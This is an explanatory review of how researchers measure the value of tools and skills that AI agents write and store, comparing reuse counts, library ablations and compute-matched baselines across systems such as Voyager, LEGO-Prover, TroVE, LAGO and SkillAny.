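# Measuring the value of tools that AI agents make, by reuse and by transfer to new tasks

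## Agent-made tools and what makes one valuable

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step, reading files, running code and using the results to decide what to do next. Many agents can also write their own tools, which here means functions, scripts or mathematical lemmas that they can reuse. A library stores these tools for later tasks. Some papers use the term "skills" instead, which also covers plain-language procedures that an agent reads and follows.

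Without a library of stored procedures, an agent works out each task from scratch. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such procedures, gives the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of error a hundred times and treats the hundred-and-first as new, because what it worked out was lost with the text of the earlier sessions. A library can save some of that work, but an agent can also fill one with code that no later task needs. Useful tools are hard to identify because most of a tool's benefit comes in tasks after the one that prompted it, and a score for that first task doesn't measure the later benefit.

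### How a library works

An agent makes a tool, checks that it works and stores it. In a later task, an agent retrieves the tool and calls it. The agent that writes the tool is the maker and the agent that later works with it is the user, though they may be the same model. Surveys divide this cycle into more stages. Jiang and colleagues count seven, from noticing a recurring pattern to revising or retiring the tool. Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, counts eight, one of which covers recording where each tool came from and how to reverse the decision to store it. Li emphasizes the check before storage most, because agents can easily produce plausible tools and only the check keeps the bad ones out.

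*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. OpenAI's model GPT-4 writes a program for the current goal, such as crafting a stone shovel. The game runs the program, and any error messages go back to GPT-4, which tries again. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the program has reached the goal. If it has, the system stores the program in a library under an embedding of its description (a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text). After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task. When a new task arrives, the system turns a rough plan and the state of the game into a query and finds the five stored programs whose descriptions are closest to it. It shows these to GPT-4, which can call them inside the new program.

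Wang and colleagues then put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four new tasks, with three attempts at each. With the library, Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts, after 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average, depending on the task. Without the library, it succeeded in 11, after 26 to 36 rounds. AutoGPT, a different agent, failed in all 12 attempts on its own and succeeded in 4 with Voyager's library. The library seems to have mainly made Voyager faster and to have helped AutoGPT complete some tasks that it failed on its own, though three attempts per task is very little data.

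A system can also be designed so that one model makes the tools and another uses them. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (LATM; Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 writes a general Python function for a type of problem from three worked examples. It writes tests from three more examples, then packages the function with demonstrations of how to turn a question into a function call. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker and much cheaper model, uses this package to answer all later questions of that type. Its accuracy at finding a meeting time that suits everyone rose from 18.9 to 100 percent.

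LATM can save money because GPT-4 makes each tool only once. Let C be the price of a call to the expensive model and c the price of a call to the cheap one. Sending n questions to the expensive model costs nC. If making the tool takes k expensive calls, making it and having the cheap model answer the questions with it costs kC + nc, which is less when n exceeds kC/(C − c). Cai and colleagues put C at more than fifteen times c, so a tool that took ten expensive calls to make would pay for itself by the eleventh question. This calculation covers only price and assumes that the cheap model with the tool answers as well as the expensive one without it.

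The idea of a growing library is older than these agents. DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) has no language model. It searches for small programs that turn given inputs into given outputs, and it stores fragments that shorten the solutions it has found. From 109 tasks on lists of numbers, it built about 20 operations, which let it write a program that sorts a list using five function calls. In the original language, the same program takes 32 calls, and finding it by brute-force search would take more than 10<sup>72</sup> years.

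### Why a reward for the current task neglects tools

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward for agents as a function of the situation, the action and the current goal. For a coding agent, the simplest reward is 1 if the finished program passes its tests and 0 if it does not, sometimes with a deduction for the time or computation used.

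A reward for solving the current task doesn't include a tool's value in later tasks. Suppose an agent can either solve a task directly or first write a general tool and use that, which takes extra effort e. Both routes earn the same reward r for the solution. If the score subtracts the extra effort, the direct route scores r and the tool route scores r − e, so training favours the direct route. Yet if the tool would have saved effort b in each of n later tasks, making it would have saved nb − e overall, which may be large. If the score ignores effort, the two routes tie and the agent has no incentive to choose either. The agent will still learn to write some tools that save effort within the current task, such as a helper function that a single program calls six times.

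If a tool helps in a later task, training will credit the choices the agent made in that task, including the choice to call the tool. It won't credit the decision to write the tool, because that decision belongs to an earlier attempt whose score is already final. *SkillMaster* (2026) similarly argues that a reward based on task success alone mixes up how well the agent carried out the task with how good the skill was, so it cannot separate a useful skill from one that only looks plausible.

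The natural fix is to reward agents directly for making tools. A flat bonus for each stored tool would encourage agents to make many tools, good or bad. A bonus proportional to a tool's later usefulness would set the right incentive, but it requires measuring that usefulness, through either observed reuse or improved results. Treating a long sequence of tasks as one attempt only partly avoids the need for this measurement, because the total reward then includes the tool's contribution but mixes it with the effects of every other decision.

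### Marginal value

The quantity to measure is the tool's marginal value, the difference it makes to future performance after costs:

V(t) = E[S(x, L + t)] − E[S(x, L)] − C(t)/N

The tool is t, and L is the rest of the library. The task x is drawn at random from the distribution of tasks the user will face, S is the user's score on x with a given library, and E is the average over such tasks. C(t) is the total cost of making, storing, retrieving and maintaining the tool over N future tasks, and dividing by N gives the cost per task.

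The subtraction is the most important part of the formula, because an agent that solves a task with a tool might have solved it anyway. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026) makes this point with pairs of runs on the same task, one with the skill and one without. A pair counts in the tool's favour if the agent succeeds only with the tool, and against it if the agent succeeds only without it. If both runs succeed or both fail, the tool has made no difference to correctness, though it may still have saved effort. *SkillTester* (2026), a benchmark for skills, also counts a skill as useful if it reaches the same result with fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or in less time.

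Making and retrieving tools takes computing, which is easy to overlook. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) examines LEGO-Prover, a system that proves theorems and collects lemmas as it goes. It estimates that each attempt used about 6 times the computing of a simpler prover with no library, and about 14 times with one of the models tested. Some of the extra computing went into breaking each proof into steps rather than into lemmas. Retrieval also takes computing. *Acquiring effective search control rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) describes PRODIGY, a planning program that learned rules to guide its own search. The rules were worth having only if their total benefit exceeded the total effort of testing whether they applied. Programs of this kind could become slower as they learned, which researchers came to call the utility problem.

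Subtracting computing from scores requires a common unit, so someone must decide how much computing a solved task is worth. If the score already includes a deduction for the user's tokens, C(t) should exclude the tokens spent reading the tool, so that they aren't counted twice.

A tool's value, V(t), depends as much on the tasks, the user and the rest of the library as on the tool itself. *A Selective Macro-learning Algorithm and its Application to the NxN Sliding-Tile Puzzle* (1998) measures the utility of a set of macros (stored sequences of moves) by how much search they save a particular solver on a particular problem, given the moves the solver already has. The utility can be negative, because every macro adds an option to consider at every step.

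A tool's value depends heavily on the task. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) compares runs of the same task with skills switched on and off, and finds that most tasks either do not need the skill or fail even with it. The benefit comes from a smaller group of tasks, so a tool's average value depends on how many future tasks belong to that group. A task's wording is a poor guide to whether it belongs, because harmful calls, like helpful ones, could look relevant to the task.

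A tool's value can also depend on the model that uses it. LATM allows a direct comparison because several models used the same tool. On puzzles about the order of five objects, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 66.4 to 79.7 percent with a tool that GPT-4 had made. GPT-4 itself went from 88.8 to 86.6 percent, a drop of about five questions out of 240, which is too few to show harm but gives no sign of a gain. A very small model called ada reached only 3 percent with the same tool. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) makes the general point that an excellent library is useless to a weak reasoner, while a strong reasoner can ignore a useless library and work things out alone.

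The model using a library may also change while the library stays the same. *SkillScaffold* (2026) measures a model's competence by letting it try each task four times without skills. Skills helped on average when only a minority of those attempts succeeded, but the average effect was negative when most or all did. A tool that helps early in training may therefore hurt later.

A tool's value depends on which other tools are available. If an agent has two nearly identical date parsers, each has almost no marginal value while the other is there, but losing both would hurt. Other tools work only in combination. DreamCoder's sorting program uses an operation that finds the n-th largest number, which in turn calls simpler learned operations, and the program would not run without them. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026) deals with such dependence among the parts of a single skill. It adds the parts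 one at a time in many different orders, always adding a part after the parts it needs, and averages the change in score that each part produces. The same averaging would make sense for whole tools, but it would require many more runs.

A tool that works perfectly can still lower scores on unrelated tasks by making the right tool harder to find. Li reports an experiment from another paper in which an agent picked the right skill 96 to 98 percent of the time from a library of 16 to 32 skills, but only 78 percent of the time with 128 skills and 64 percent with 256.

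### Three invented tools

The example below and its numbers are invented. An agent answers questions about a company's files. Without tools, it solves 18 of the 30 tasks it has practised on and 60 of 100 fresh tasks, which it did not see while writing its tools. The agent has written three tools, and each row of the table shows the results when the library holds only that tool.

| Library | Length in lines | Practised tasks with a call | Fresh tasks with a call | Practised tasks solved (of 30) | Fresh tasks solved (of 100) |
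|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | – | – | 18 | 60 |
| Parser | 40 | 4 | 12 | 21 | 68 |
| Wrapper | 3 | 27 | 90 | 18 | 60 |
| Answer table | 60 | 30 | 5 | 30 | 60 |

The parser reads an occasional, messy invoice format. It saves the agent from writing 10 lines in each of the 12 fresh tasks where the agent calls it. The wrapper renames the ordinary command for opening a file. It is a trivial wrapper, meaning a tool that only repackages something the agent could already do in one step. The agent calls it in almost every task, but it changes nothing. The answer table holds the answers to the 30 questions the agent practised on. The agent also consults it in 5 fresh tasks, where it does not help.

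These three tools will rank differently depending on whether the measure is a count of calls, a comparison of solved tasks, a test on new tasks only, or a count of lines saved.

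## Counting how often a tool is reused

The simplest way to estimate a tool's value is to count how often agents use it after the task that prompted it. A program can do this from logs, without running any task again. In the invented example, the agent calls the wrapper in 117 of its 130 tasks, the answer table in 35 and the parser in 16. This count ranks the wrapper first, although the wrapper changes nothing, and the parser last.

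The ranking also depends on which tasks the count includes. The answer table ranks first if the count includes only the practised tasks, but last, behind the parser, if it includes only the fresh ones.

### What counts as reuse

A log can record several kinds of contact between an agent and a stored tool. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate tools and skills, separates exposure (the agent can see the tool's name or description), retrieval (a search ranks the tool highly), activation (the agent loads or runs it) and use (the agent's later actions follow it). Agents ignore some of the tools a search returns, so retrievals will usually outnumber uses.

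Berlot-Attwell and colleagues say that an agent has reused a tool n times if the tool appears in n + 1 solutions, because the first appearance is the original use. They look for direct reuse by checking whether another solution contains the tool's exact text (verbatim reuse) or its name (name reuse). Checking for the name allows for small changes to the tool, such as new comments, but can also count a different tool with the same name.

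A reuse rate needs a denominator, and the choice of denominator can change the figure a great deal. Suppose an agent with a library of 50 tools works through 100 tasks in 1,000 steps. It makes 60 calls, spread over 40 tasks, all to the same 5 tools. A report could describe this behaviour as 0.6 calls per task, a call in 40 percent of tasks, a call in 6 percent of steps, or use of 10 percent of the library.

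### Lemmas and functions that agents rarely reused

LEGO-Prover turns proofs in ordinary English into proofs in Isabelle, a language in which a computer checks every step. Its prover breaks the English proof into steps and lists lemmas that might help. It then retrieves related lemmas from the library and prompts a language model with them to write a formal proof, which Isabelle accepts or rejects. Meanwhile, the evolver tries to prove the lemmas on the prover's list and rewrites stored lemmas to make them more useful. The system can attempt each problem 100 times.

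In tests on miniF2F, a set of olympiad-level problems, LEGO-Prover learned over 20,000 lemmas. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues searched the public logs of its 495 successful attempts for reuse. The prover received only 1,233 of the lemmas in those attempts, and just one appeared verbatim in two proofs. Six had names that appeared in two proofs, and none had a name that appeared in three. The single verbatim reuse amounts to 0.2 percent of the proofs, 0.08 percent of the lemmas the prover received, or less than 0.005 percent of the library. The logs leave out failed attempts and the evolver's work, so they may miss some reuse.

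TroVE writes Python programs to answer a stream of word problems, without an answer key. For each problem, a language model writes 15 programs. Five don't use its library of helper functions, five create a new function that the library can keep, and five use a function already in it. TroVE then chooses an answer by majority vote.

TroVE's developers had not released their logs, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran the system again on MATH, a large set of mathematics questions. The final libraries held only 15 functions, all from three of the seven subjects. One correct solution reused a function that checks for perfect squares, and two reused a function that checks for prime numbers. That makes 3 successful reuses in 3,201 questions, or about 0.1 percent. However, 2 of the 15 functions, or 13 percent, were reused. The rate per question is low both because TroVE stored few functions and because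 it seldom reused them.

These counts exclude lines such as "import math", which TroVE also stores. TroVE shows the model its whole library, but a model would often write such a line anyway, so nobody can tell whether it copied the line from the library. Including these lines would probably have raised the counts without adding much evidence about the library.

A reuse count can also be low because of the tasks. After reading the MATH questions, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tentatively concluded that the questions offer little opportunity for reuse, because they are too varied and standard Python libraries already cover what they have in common.

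In a later audit, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran LEGO-Prover with newer models. The largest run used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and produced 189 successful proofs. A retrieved lemma appeared verbatim in 13 of them, and the name of one appeared in 47, so the model was able to use the lemmas it received. But none of the 583 lemmas that the prover received in successful attempts appeared verbatim in proofs of more than one problem. The name of one lemma did, but in a faulty step that LEGO-Prover's automatic corrections then replaced. Smaller runs with GPT-4o and o3-mini showed no direct reuse. If LEGO-Prover's lemmas were useful at all, each seems to have been useful for only one problem.

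### Measuring soft reuse

An agent can also copy a stored lemma and edit it, the way a programmer reuses an old script. LEGO-Prover's developers thought many of their lemmas helped this way. Exact matching misses such soft reuse, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues built a score for it from the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another.

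They first split the lemma and the solution into pieces at the spaces. They then find the cheapest way to turn the lemma into the solution, where each deletion or replacement costs 1 and insertions are free. Insertions cost nothing because a proof normally contains much more than one lemma. The total cost, d, lies between 0 and the number of pieces in the lemma, N. Dividing d by N gives the share of the lemma that had to change. The paper's text defines the score as this share, but in its worked examples near copies score close to 1, so the reported figures appear to be

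soft use = 1 − d/N

For instance, the stored line "total = price * quantity" has five pieces. To match a solution that contains "total = price * ( 1 + tax ) * amount", only "quantity" needs replacing, and inserting the tax calculation adds no cost. The cost is 1, so the score is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

A score like this means little on its own, because texts on similar subjects resemble each other anyway. In one of the paper's examples, a near copy scored 0.96 and a largely irrelevant lemma scored 0.378. Two lemmas that were more relevant but too specialized still scored about 0.7. Short lemmas tend to score higher, because a long proof is likely to contain most of their pieces. The score can also be low when a proof imitates a lemma's structure in different words.

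Berlot-Attwell and colleagues compared the lemmas that the prover received with others from the same library that it never saw. The same model had written both groups for the same set of problems, so they were similar in style and subject. The prover could not have copied a lemma it never saw, so any resemblance between that lemma and the proof must have another cause. A third group contained unrelated lemmas written by humans.

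For every possible threshold, the researchers calculated the share of each group that scored at least that high in at least one solution. At high thresholds, the retrieved lemmas had the largest share, which is evidence of soft use. But the share that reached the threshold in at least two solutions was no larger for retrieved lemmas than for lemmas the prover never saw, so there was no sign of soft reuse. This was partly because, for some problems, the search retrieved no lemmas that it also retrieved for any other problem, which left the prover no chance to reuse any.

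If a system solves more problems with a library but almost never uses a tool twice, the gain cannot come from caching, which means doing work once and reusing the result later. Caching cannot lower the cost of running the system either, because any savings would have to come from repeated use.

A library could still help in other ways. Zhang points out that a skill's name and description can change an agent's behaviour even when the agent never opens the skill. LEGO-Prover's evolver might also have built new lemmas from old ones. Testing these possibilities requires running the system without reuse, as Berlot-Attwell and colleagues did for LEGO-Prover and TroVE.

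### Newer systems with high rates

Some systems from 2026 have far higher reported reuse figures. *LAGO* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose library holds whole specialized agents, called options. Each option includes a role description, a list of the tools it may use, a stopping rule and a check on its result. A coordinating model divides each task into subtasks, and for each subtask it either retrieves an option from the library or creates a new one. The reuse rate is the number of retrieved options divided by the total number of options the system runs.

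Over a stream of 50 tasks, this rate was between 78.8 and 86.4 percent, depending on the coordinating model. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as coordinator, the system created 24 options and retrieved options 89 times. With a version of Qwen3-30B further trained to divide up tasks, it created 31 and retrieved options 197 times, raising retrievals per task from 1.78 to 3.94. Most of that increase came from smaller subtasks, since the system ran about 4.6 options per task with the trained Qwen model and 2.3 with DeepSeek. An agent can therefore raise its calls per task just by dividing its work into more pieces.

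Wu and colleagues warn that the reuse rate measures retrieval activity and does not show that the retrieved content helped. Their other results support this caution. On 50 SWE-bench Pro tasks, which require changes to real software projects, the system solved 50 percent with DeepSeek coordinating and 40 percent with the trained Qwen model, even though DeepSeek had the lower reuse rate. The comparison is loose because they measured reuse in a separate run.

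The starting library also affects reuse. In another run of 150 tasks, LAGO reached a reuse rate of 84.4 percent, but it began with 123 options from earlier tasks. The system merged near-duplicates at the outset, which left about 80. Merging tends to raise the count for each remaining tool, because that tool receives calls that several similar tools would have shared. By contrast, LEGO-Prover's evolver often produced slight variations of the same lemma, which makes verbatim reuse less likely.

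*SkillAny* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measures reuse by steps. Its agent works on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. After each run that a model judges successful, the system looks for useful sequences of two to five actions, such as filling in and submitting a form, and turns them into short programs. At every later step, it offers the agent the five stored programs that best fit the task and the current page, and the agent can call one or take an ordinary action.

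With GPT-4.1, the agent called a stored skill in 31 percent of its steps on the code-hosting site GitLab and 56 percent on the shopping site. The other three sites fell in between. Li and colleagues calculate the share separately for each task and then average over tasks:

utilization = (1/N) Σ Kᵢ/Hᵢ

Here N is the number of tasks, Hᵢ is the number of steps in task i, and Kᵢ is the number of those steps that call a skill. The average gives short and long tasks equal weight. If an agent calls a skill in one of 2 steps in one task and one of 10 in another, its utilization is 30 percent, although only 2 of its 12 steps, or 17 percent, include a call. The average includes failed tasks. It also includes early tasks for which the library was still empty, which lower it. A call counts as one step even if it carries out five browser actions, so the share of actions that come from skills may be higher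 than the utilization.

The four systems count quite different things:

| System | What counts | Divided by | Must the task succeed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEGO-Prover | A lemma that appears verbatim in a second proof | Lemmas that reached the prover | Yes | 1 of 1,233 |
| TroVE | A stored function that reappears in a correct solution | All test questions | Yes | 3 of 3,201 |
| LAGO | An option that the system retrieves for a subtask | All options that it runs | No | 78.8–86.4% |
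| SkillAny | A step that calls a stored skill | Steps in each task, averaged over tasks | No | 31–56% |

Different definitions of reuse explain part of the gap. If retrieval counted as reuse, LEGO-Prover would also show frequent reuse, because its prover received about 2.5 different lemmas for every successful proof. The audits counted a lemma as reused only when it appeared in the proofs of two problems.

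The tasks also differ. Tasks on one website share the same menus and forms, and SkillAny keeps a separate library for each site. Many software tasks involve finding a fault or running the tests, so an agent can reuse a general-purpose option for such work many times. A lemma about one function has few other uses. More general tools are easier to reuse, but a very general tool may add little to what the agent can already do, as the wrapper shows.

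The newer systems also use stronger models. TroVE ran on CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, and LEGO-Prover originally used GPT-3.5. A stronger model is probably not enough by itself to produce reuse, since LEGO-Prover still showed no direct reuse with GPT-4o or o3-mini, though those runs were small. None of these papers applies one definition to all four systems, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the definitions, the tasks or the models.

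### How models and instructions change the count

One agent can use the same tool far more often than another. In *Skill-Use*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 177 tasks, each with a relevant skill available. The agents saw only the skill's name, file path and short description, and had to open the file to read the rest. They opened it in 32 to 97 percent of tasks, depending on the model and the software that ran it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened the skill in 32 percent of tasks in Claude Code and 65 percent in Codex, two programs that manage an agent's tools and context. When it did open a skill in Claude Code, it followed the procedure nearly as well as GPT-5.5, which opened the skill 97 percent of the time. Its low count came from failing to recognize when a skill applied, not from flaws in the skills.

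A library can also contain many tools that no agent opens. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) gave agents 83 skills for finding faults in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. No combination of model and software opened more than 27 of them. With identical software and skills, GPT-5.5 opened at least one skill in all 40 audits and DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened none, so a count based on DeepSeek alone would have suggested that the library had no value.

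How often an agent reuses a skill also depends on its instructions. SkillAny's prompt tells the agent to prefer a stored skill if it fits the next step, which probably accounts for some of its high utilization. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) tested an agent without any instruction to load a skill. The agent loaded the starting skill in none of 75 episodes on one benchmark and in 21 of 120 on another. Whether it loaded a skill depended largely on the skill's description.

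In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) published their plan for a direct test of instructions to use skills before running the trials, so they have no findings yet. They will compare four levels of pressure: no instruction, "Use skills where relevant", "You must use available skills", and an order to use a named skill. For each kind of task, they will choose a skill description that agents respond to about half the time, so the rate can rise or fall.

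The plan also includes trials in which every available skill is irrelevant, to test whether stronger instructions lead agents to open skills they don't need. That would raise the count without any benefit. With only 10 trials per condition, two rates must differ by at least 40 percentage points to be statistically significant, so the study could miss smaller effects. Lee and colleagues also note that an agent that opens the skill gets the same score whether it does the task well or badly.

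### High counts and useful tools

An agent that opens many skills may be opening the wrong ones. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the right skill for each task along with other skills, and increased the total number of skills from 5 to 100. The share of opened skills that were right for the task fell from 29.6 to 3.3 percent, but the share of tasks solved changed little, from 36.4 to 39.3 percent. Some agents solved a task without the right skill, perhaps because a related one helped enough, and others opened the right skill and still failed.

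In SkillAny's results, more frequent use also did not guarantee a larger gain. On the shopping site, where the agent called skills most often, it solved 5.9 percentage points more tasks than an agent without skills. On the forum, it called skills in only 38 percent of steps, but the gain was 14.1 points. The results cover five websites, which are too few to establish a pattern.

Comparing success in runs where an agent called a tool with success in runs where it did not can mislead, because the agent chooses when to call the tool. In *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark of skills for varied tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 56.8 percent of the trials in which it opened a skill and 50.1 percent of all trials, but it may have opened skills more often on tasks that were easier for it. In a study Zhang describes, runs that retrieved a skill succeeded more often than runs that did not, but the tasks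 that triggered retrieval were easier from the start. When the researchers reran those tasks with skills switched off, the agent did better.

### Counting only successful reuse

A stricter count, like the one in the audit of TroVE, includes a reuse only if the task succeeds. Hu and Huang (2026), in *Imitation Holds a Key to Evolution*, use a similar condition to decide which stored steps their system may reuse. The system, a set of fixed rules with no language model, produces financial reports by selecting records, dealing with duplicates and converting amounts. If a report fails its checks, the system replaces the faulty step, tries the new version on a small sample and then checks the full report.

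The system can use a step from the start of a later task only after the step has been part of at least two different tasks that passed every check. The step must also have a score of at least 0.7, where s is its number of successes and f its number of failures:

q = (s + 1)/(s + f + 2)

The added constants keep a step from getting a perfect score after one success. Two successes and no failures give 3/4, which meets the threshold. A step that has failed once needs four successes to meet it. In the experiments, the checks were exact and the right step never failed them, so the threshold had no effect beyond that of the two-task rule. A comparison system without the threshold did equally well. Hu and Huang caution that two different tasks are not two independent pieces of evidence, since a step can pass on similar inputs and fail on others.

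All three invented tools would satisfy the two-task rule. For the score, suppose that each task in which the agent calls the tool counts as a success if the agent solves it. The answer table has 30 successes on the practised tasks and at most 5 failures on the fresh ones, so it scores at least 31/37, or 0.84, and passes. The parser has between 11 and 16 successes in its 16 tasks, depending on how many the agent would have solved anyway, so it scores between 0.67 and 0.94 and might fail. The wrapper has at most 78 successes in 117 tasks, so it scores at most 79/119, or 0.66. It narrowly fails, but only because the agent finds these tasks fairly hard. If the agent solved 80 percent of the tasks with or without the wrapper, the wrapper would pass easily even though it would still contribute nothing.

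## Comparing results with and without the library

In a library ablation, researchers rerun the same tasks with all or part of the library removed. The drop in solved tasks is an estimate of what the removed part contributed. Unlike counting how often a tool is called, this comparison gives the tool no credit for tasks the agent would have solved without it.

In the invented example, the agent solves 18 of the 30 tasks it practised on without any tool. It still solves 18 with the wrapper, so the wrapper scores zero even though it is called the most. The agent solves 21 with the parser and all 30 with the answer table. The answer table scores highest because it holds the answers to exactly these tasks, a flaw that shows up only on tasks the agent has not seen.

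### What to remove

The broadest ablation removes every tool from the library. The agent may also lose the instructions that describe the tools, the search that finds them and the model calls that test and improve them. If its score falls, any of these losses could be the reason.

A narrower ablation lets the agent write, correct and use tools within one problem but not carry them over to others, so any difference in scores comes from reuse across problems. In systems with a separate mode for using stored tools, such as TroVE's import mode, researchers can switch off that mode alone. The narrowest ablation removes a single tool from the library.

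A comparison is usually most informative when the two runs differ as little as possible, because that leaves the fewest explanations for a difference in scores. In *Skill Following* (2026), agents attempt each task twice, with the same task prompt, settings and random seed (the number that starts the model's random choices). The only difference is that one run has a tool for searching the skill library.

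Removing even one tool also shortens the text that the model reads, which can itself affect the results. *What Is a Skill Worth?* separates the two effects by removing part of a skill in one run and replacing it with neutral filler of the same length in another. If the model does better with the part than with filler, but no better than with the shorter prompt, the part's content is useful but too long, and an editor should shorten it rather than delete it.

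*SkillCenter* (2026) applies the same idea to a whole library. It compares agents with no skills, with three skills found by keyword search, and with three irrelevant skills of similar length as a placebo. Agents with the skills from the search never did better than agents with irrelevant skills or no skills. In a separate test, agents received the one skill that the task needed, and it made a decisive difference only where the model lacked the knowledge in it.

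### LEGO-Prover and TroVE without reuse

The TroVE paper compared the full system with a version that used only one of its three ways of writing programs. On number theory questions, the restricted version scored 16 percent and the full system 25 percent, which looked like good evidence that the library helped.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues made a smaller change by switching off import mode. The model never saw the library but still wrote 15 programs for each question, 8 plain ones and 7 that create a new helper function. Over five runs, average accuracy on number theory rose from 25.8 to 29.0 percent. The version without reuse did better in three of the four subjects tested, and the difference was statistically significant in two of them. The full system was slightly ahead only in geometry, where its library contained only import statements.

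This ablation replaced the five import-mode programs with five written without the library. It therefore shows that using the library for those five attempts was usually worse than writing more programs without it. The library might still help a system that could consult it without giving up any attempts.

To test the effect of sharing lemmas between problems in LEGO-Prover, the researchers gave each theorem its own databases. The system could still propose lemmas, prove them and correct its mistakes, but it could not use lemmas from other theorems. They ran both versions twice on 12 randomly chosen problems, with up to 50 attempts per problem. In both trials, the full system solved one more problem than the version without sharing.

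At most two stored lemmas helped with the proofs that only the full system found, and both were very basic. One was that a square is never negative, and the other was a simple rearrangement of a quadratic equation. The proofs did not copy either lemma, so the model may not have used them.

The LEGO-Prover result is much weaker evidence than the TroVE result. With only 12 problems, each one changes the score by more than 8 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a useful library. A small set of problems also gives the system less to learn from and fewer chances to reuse what it learns. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues acknowledge this and say they used a subset because of cost.

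### Giving both systems the same budget

If sharing lemmas adds so little, something else must explain LEGO-Prover's published lead over simpler systems. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggest that LEGO-Prover used more computing. To test this, they compared it with a compute-matched baseline, which has the same computing budget but no library.

The baseline was Draft-Sketch-Prove, which prompts a model to turn an English proof directly into an Isabelle proof. LEGO-Prover's developers gave both systems the same number of attempts, but this count leaves out the evolver, which works on lemmas in the background. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues used the price of the model calls to estimate that one LEGO-Prover attempt took about 6 times as much computing as a baseline attempt, or 14 times as much with o3-mini.

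They then counted only the LEGO-Prover attempts that fit within the baseline's budget. With GPT-4o mini, for example, 100 baseline attempts cost about as much as 17 LEGO-Prover attempts. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Share of test set | Baseline | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
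| GPT-4o | 20% | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 25.0 | 29.2 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 25.0 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| o3-mini | 10% | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |
| o3-mini | 5% | 19.4 | 36.1 | 19.4 |

With GPT-4o and o3-mini, LEGO-Prover led when both systems had the same number of attempts, but the lead disappeared or became negligible at equal cost. With GPT-4o mini, it was behind at equal attempts and further behind at equal cost. The GPT-4o mini result is the most reliable because it covers the whole test set, while the 5 percent subsets contain only about 12 problems.

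Cutting LEGO-Prover short could be unfair to it, since a library may need time to grow before it becomes useful. The researchers therefore also gave the baseline extra attempts until it had spent about as much as a full LEGO-Prover run. The baseline stayed ahead of LEGO-Prover or within one standard deviation of it throughout. They could not afford to finish this test with o3-mini, so LEGO-Prover might still improve late in a full run with that model.

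*A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TROVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell et al., 2025) found a similar problem with TroVE. TroVE's developers had reported 20 percent accuracy for TroVE and 12 percent for a baseline that only wrote plain programs. The baseline's score suggested that it had written far fewer than 15 programs per question. When allowed to write 15, it reached 24 percent, while TroVE scored 22 percent in the rerun.

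TroVE's code also contained an error that had lowered its score. It should have chosen the most common answer among all 15 programs, but it chose one answer from each group of five and then voted among those three, which discarded information about how common each answer was. With the error corrected, TroVE reached 25 percent, but its one-point lead over the baseline was not statistically significant.

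A majority vote could hide an advantage if TroVE found more correct answers but the vote didn't select them. To check, Sesterhenn and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of the 15 programs was right. By this measure, TroVE solved 44 percent of the questions and the baseline 43 percent. TroVE produced more distinct answers per question, 5.5 on average against 4.8, but this hardly increased the number of questions with a correct answer.

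Both systems made the same number of model calls in this comparison, but this only roughly equalizes the computation they used. TroVE's import prompts include the whole library, so those calls are longer than calls without it. Counting tokens instead would probably make the comparison slightly less favourable to TroVE.

### Later results

These studies of LEGO-Prover and TroVE have an author in common, mostly cover mathematics and use models that are now old. Sesterhenn and colleagues report similar but preliminary results on questions about tables. Later work on theorem proving has not disputed the LEGO-Prover result. *DreamProver* (2026) and *VeriBase* (2026), which describe newer systems for building lemma libraries, both cite it as a known weakness of LEGO-Prover.

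Newer models have produced similar results outside mathematics. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) tested three systems that learn as they work through 655 tasks on four WebArena websites. One, ASI, writes Python functions that carry out several browser actions. The other two, AWM and ReasoningBank, store written workflows and lessons. All three could take up to 10 steps per task, while the comparison agent had no library but could take up to 15.

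The agent without a library had the highest average success rate with all three models. ASI came second each time:

| Model | No library, 15 steps: solved | Tokens per task | ASI, 10 steps: solved | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.8% | 73,600 | 41.0% | 107,300 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.7% | 90,200 | 29.0% | 99,800 |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 42.1% | 95,500 | 40.2% | 125,800 |

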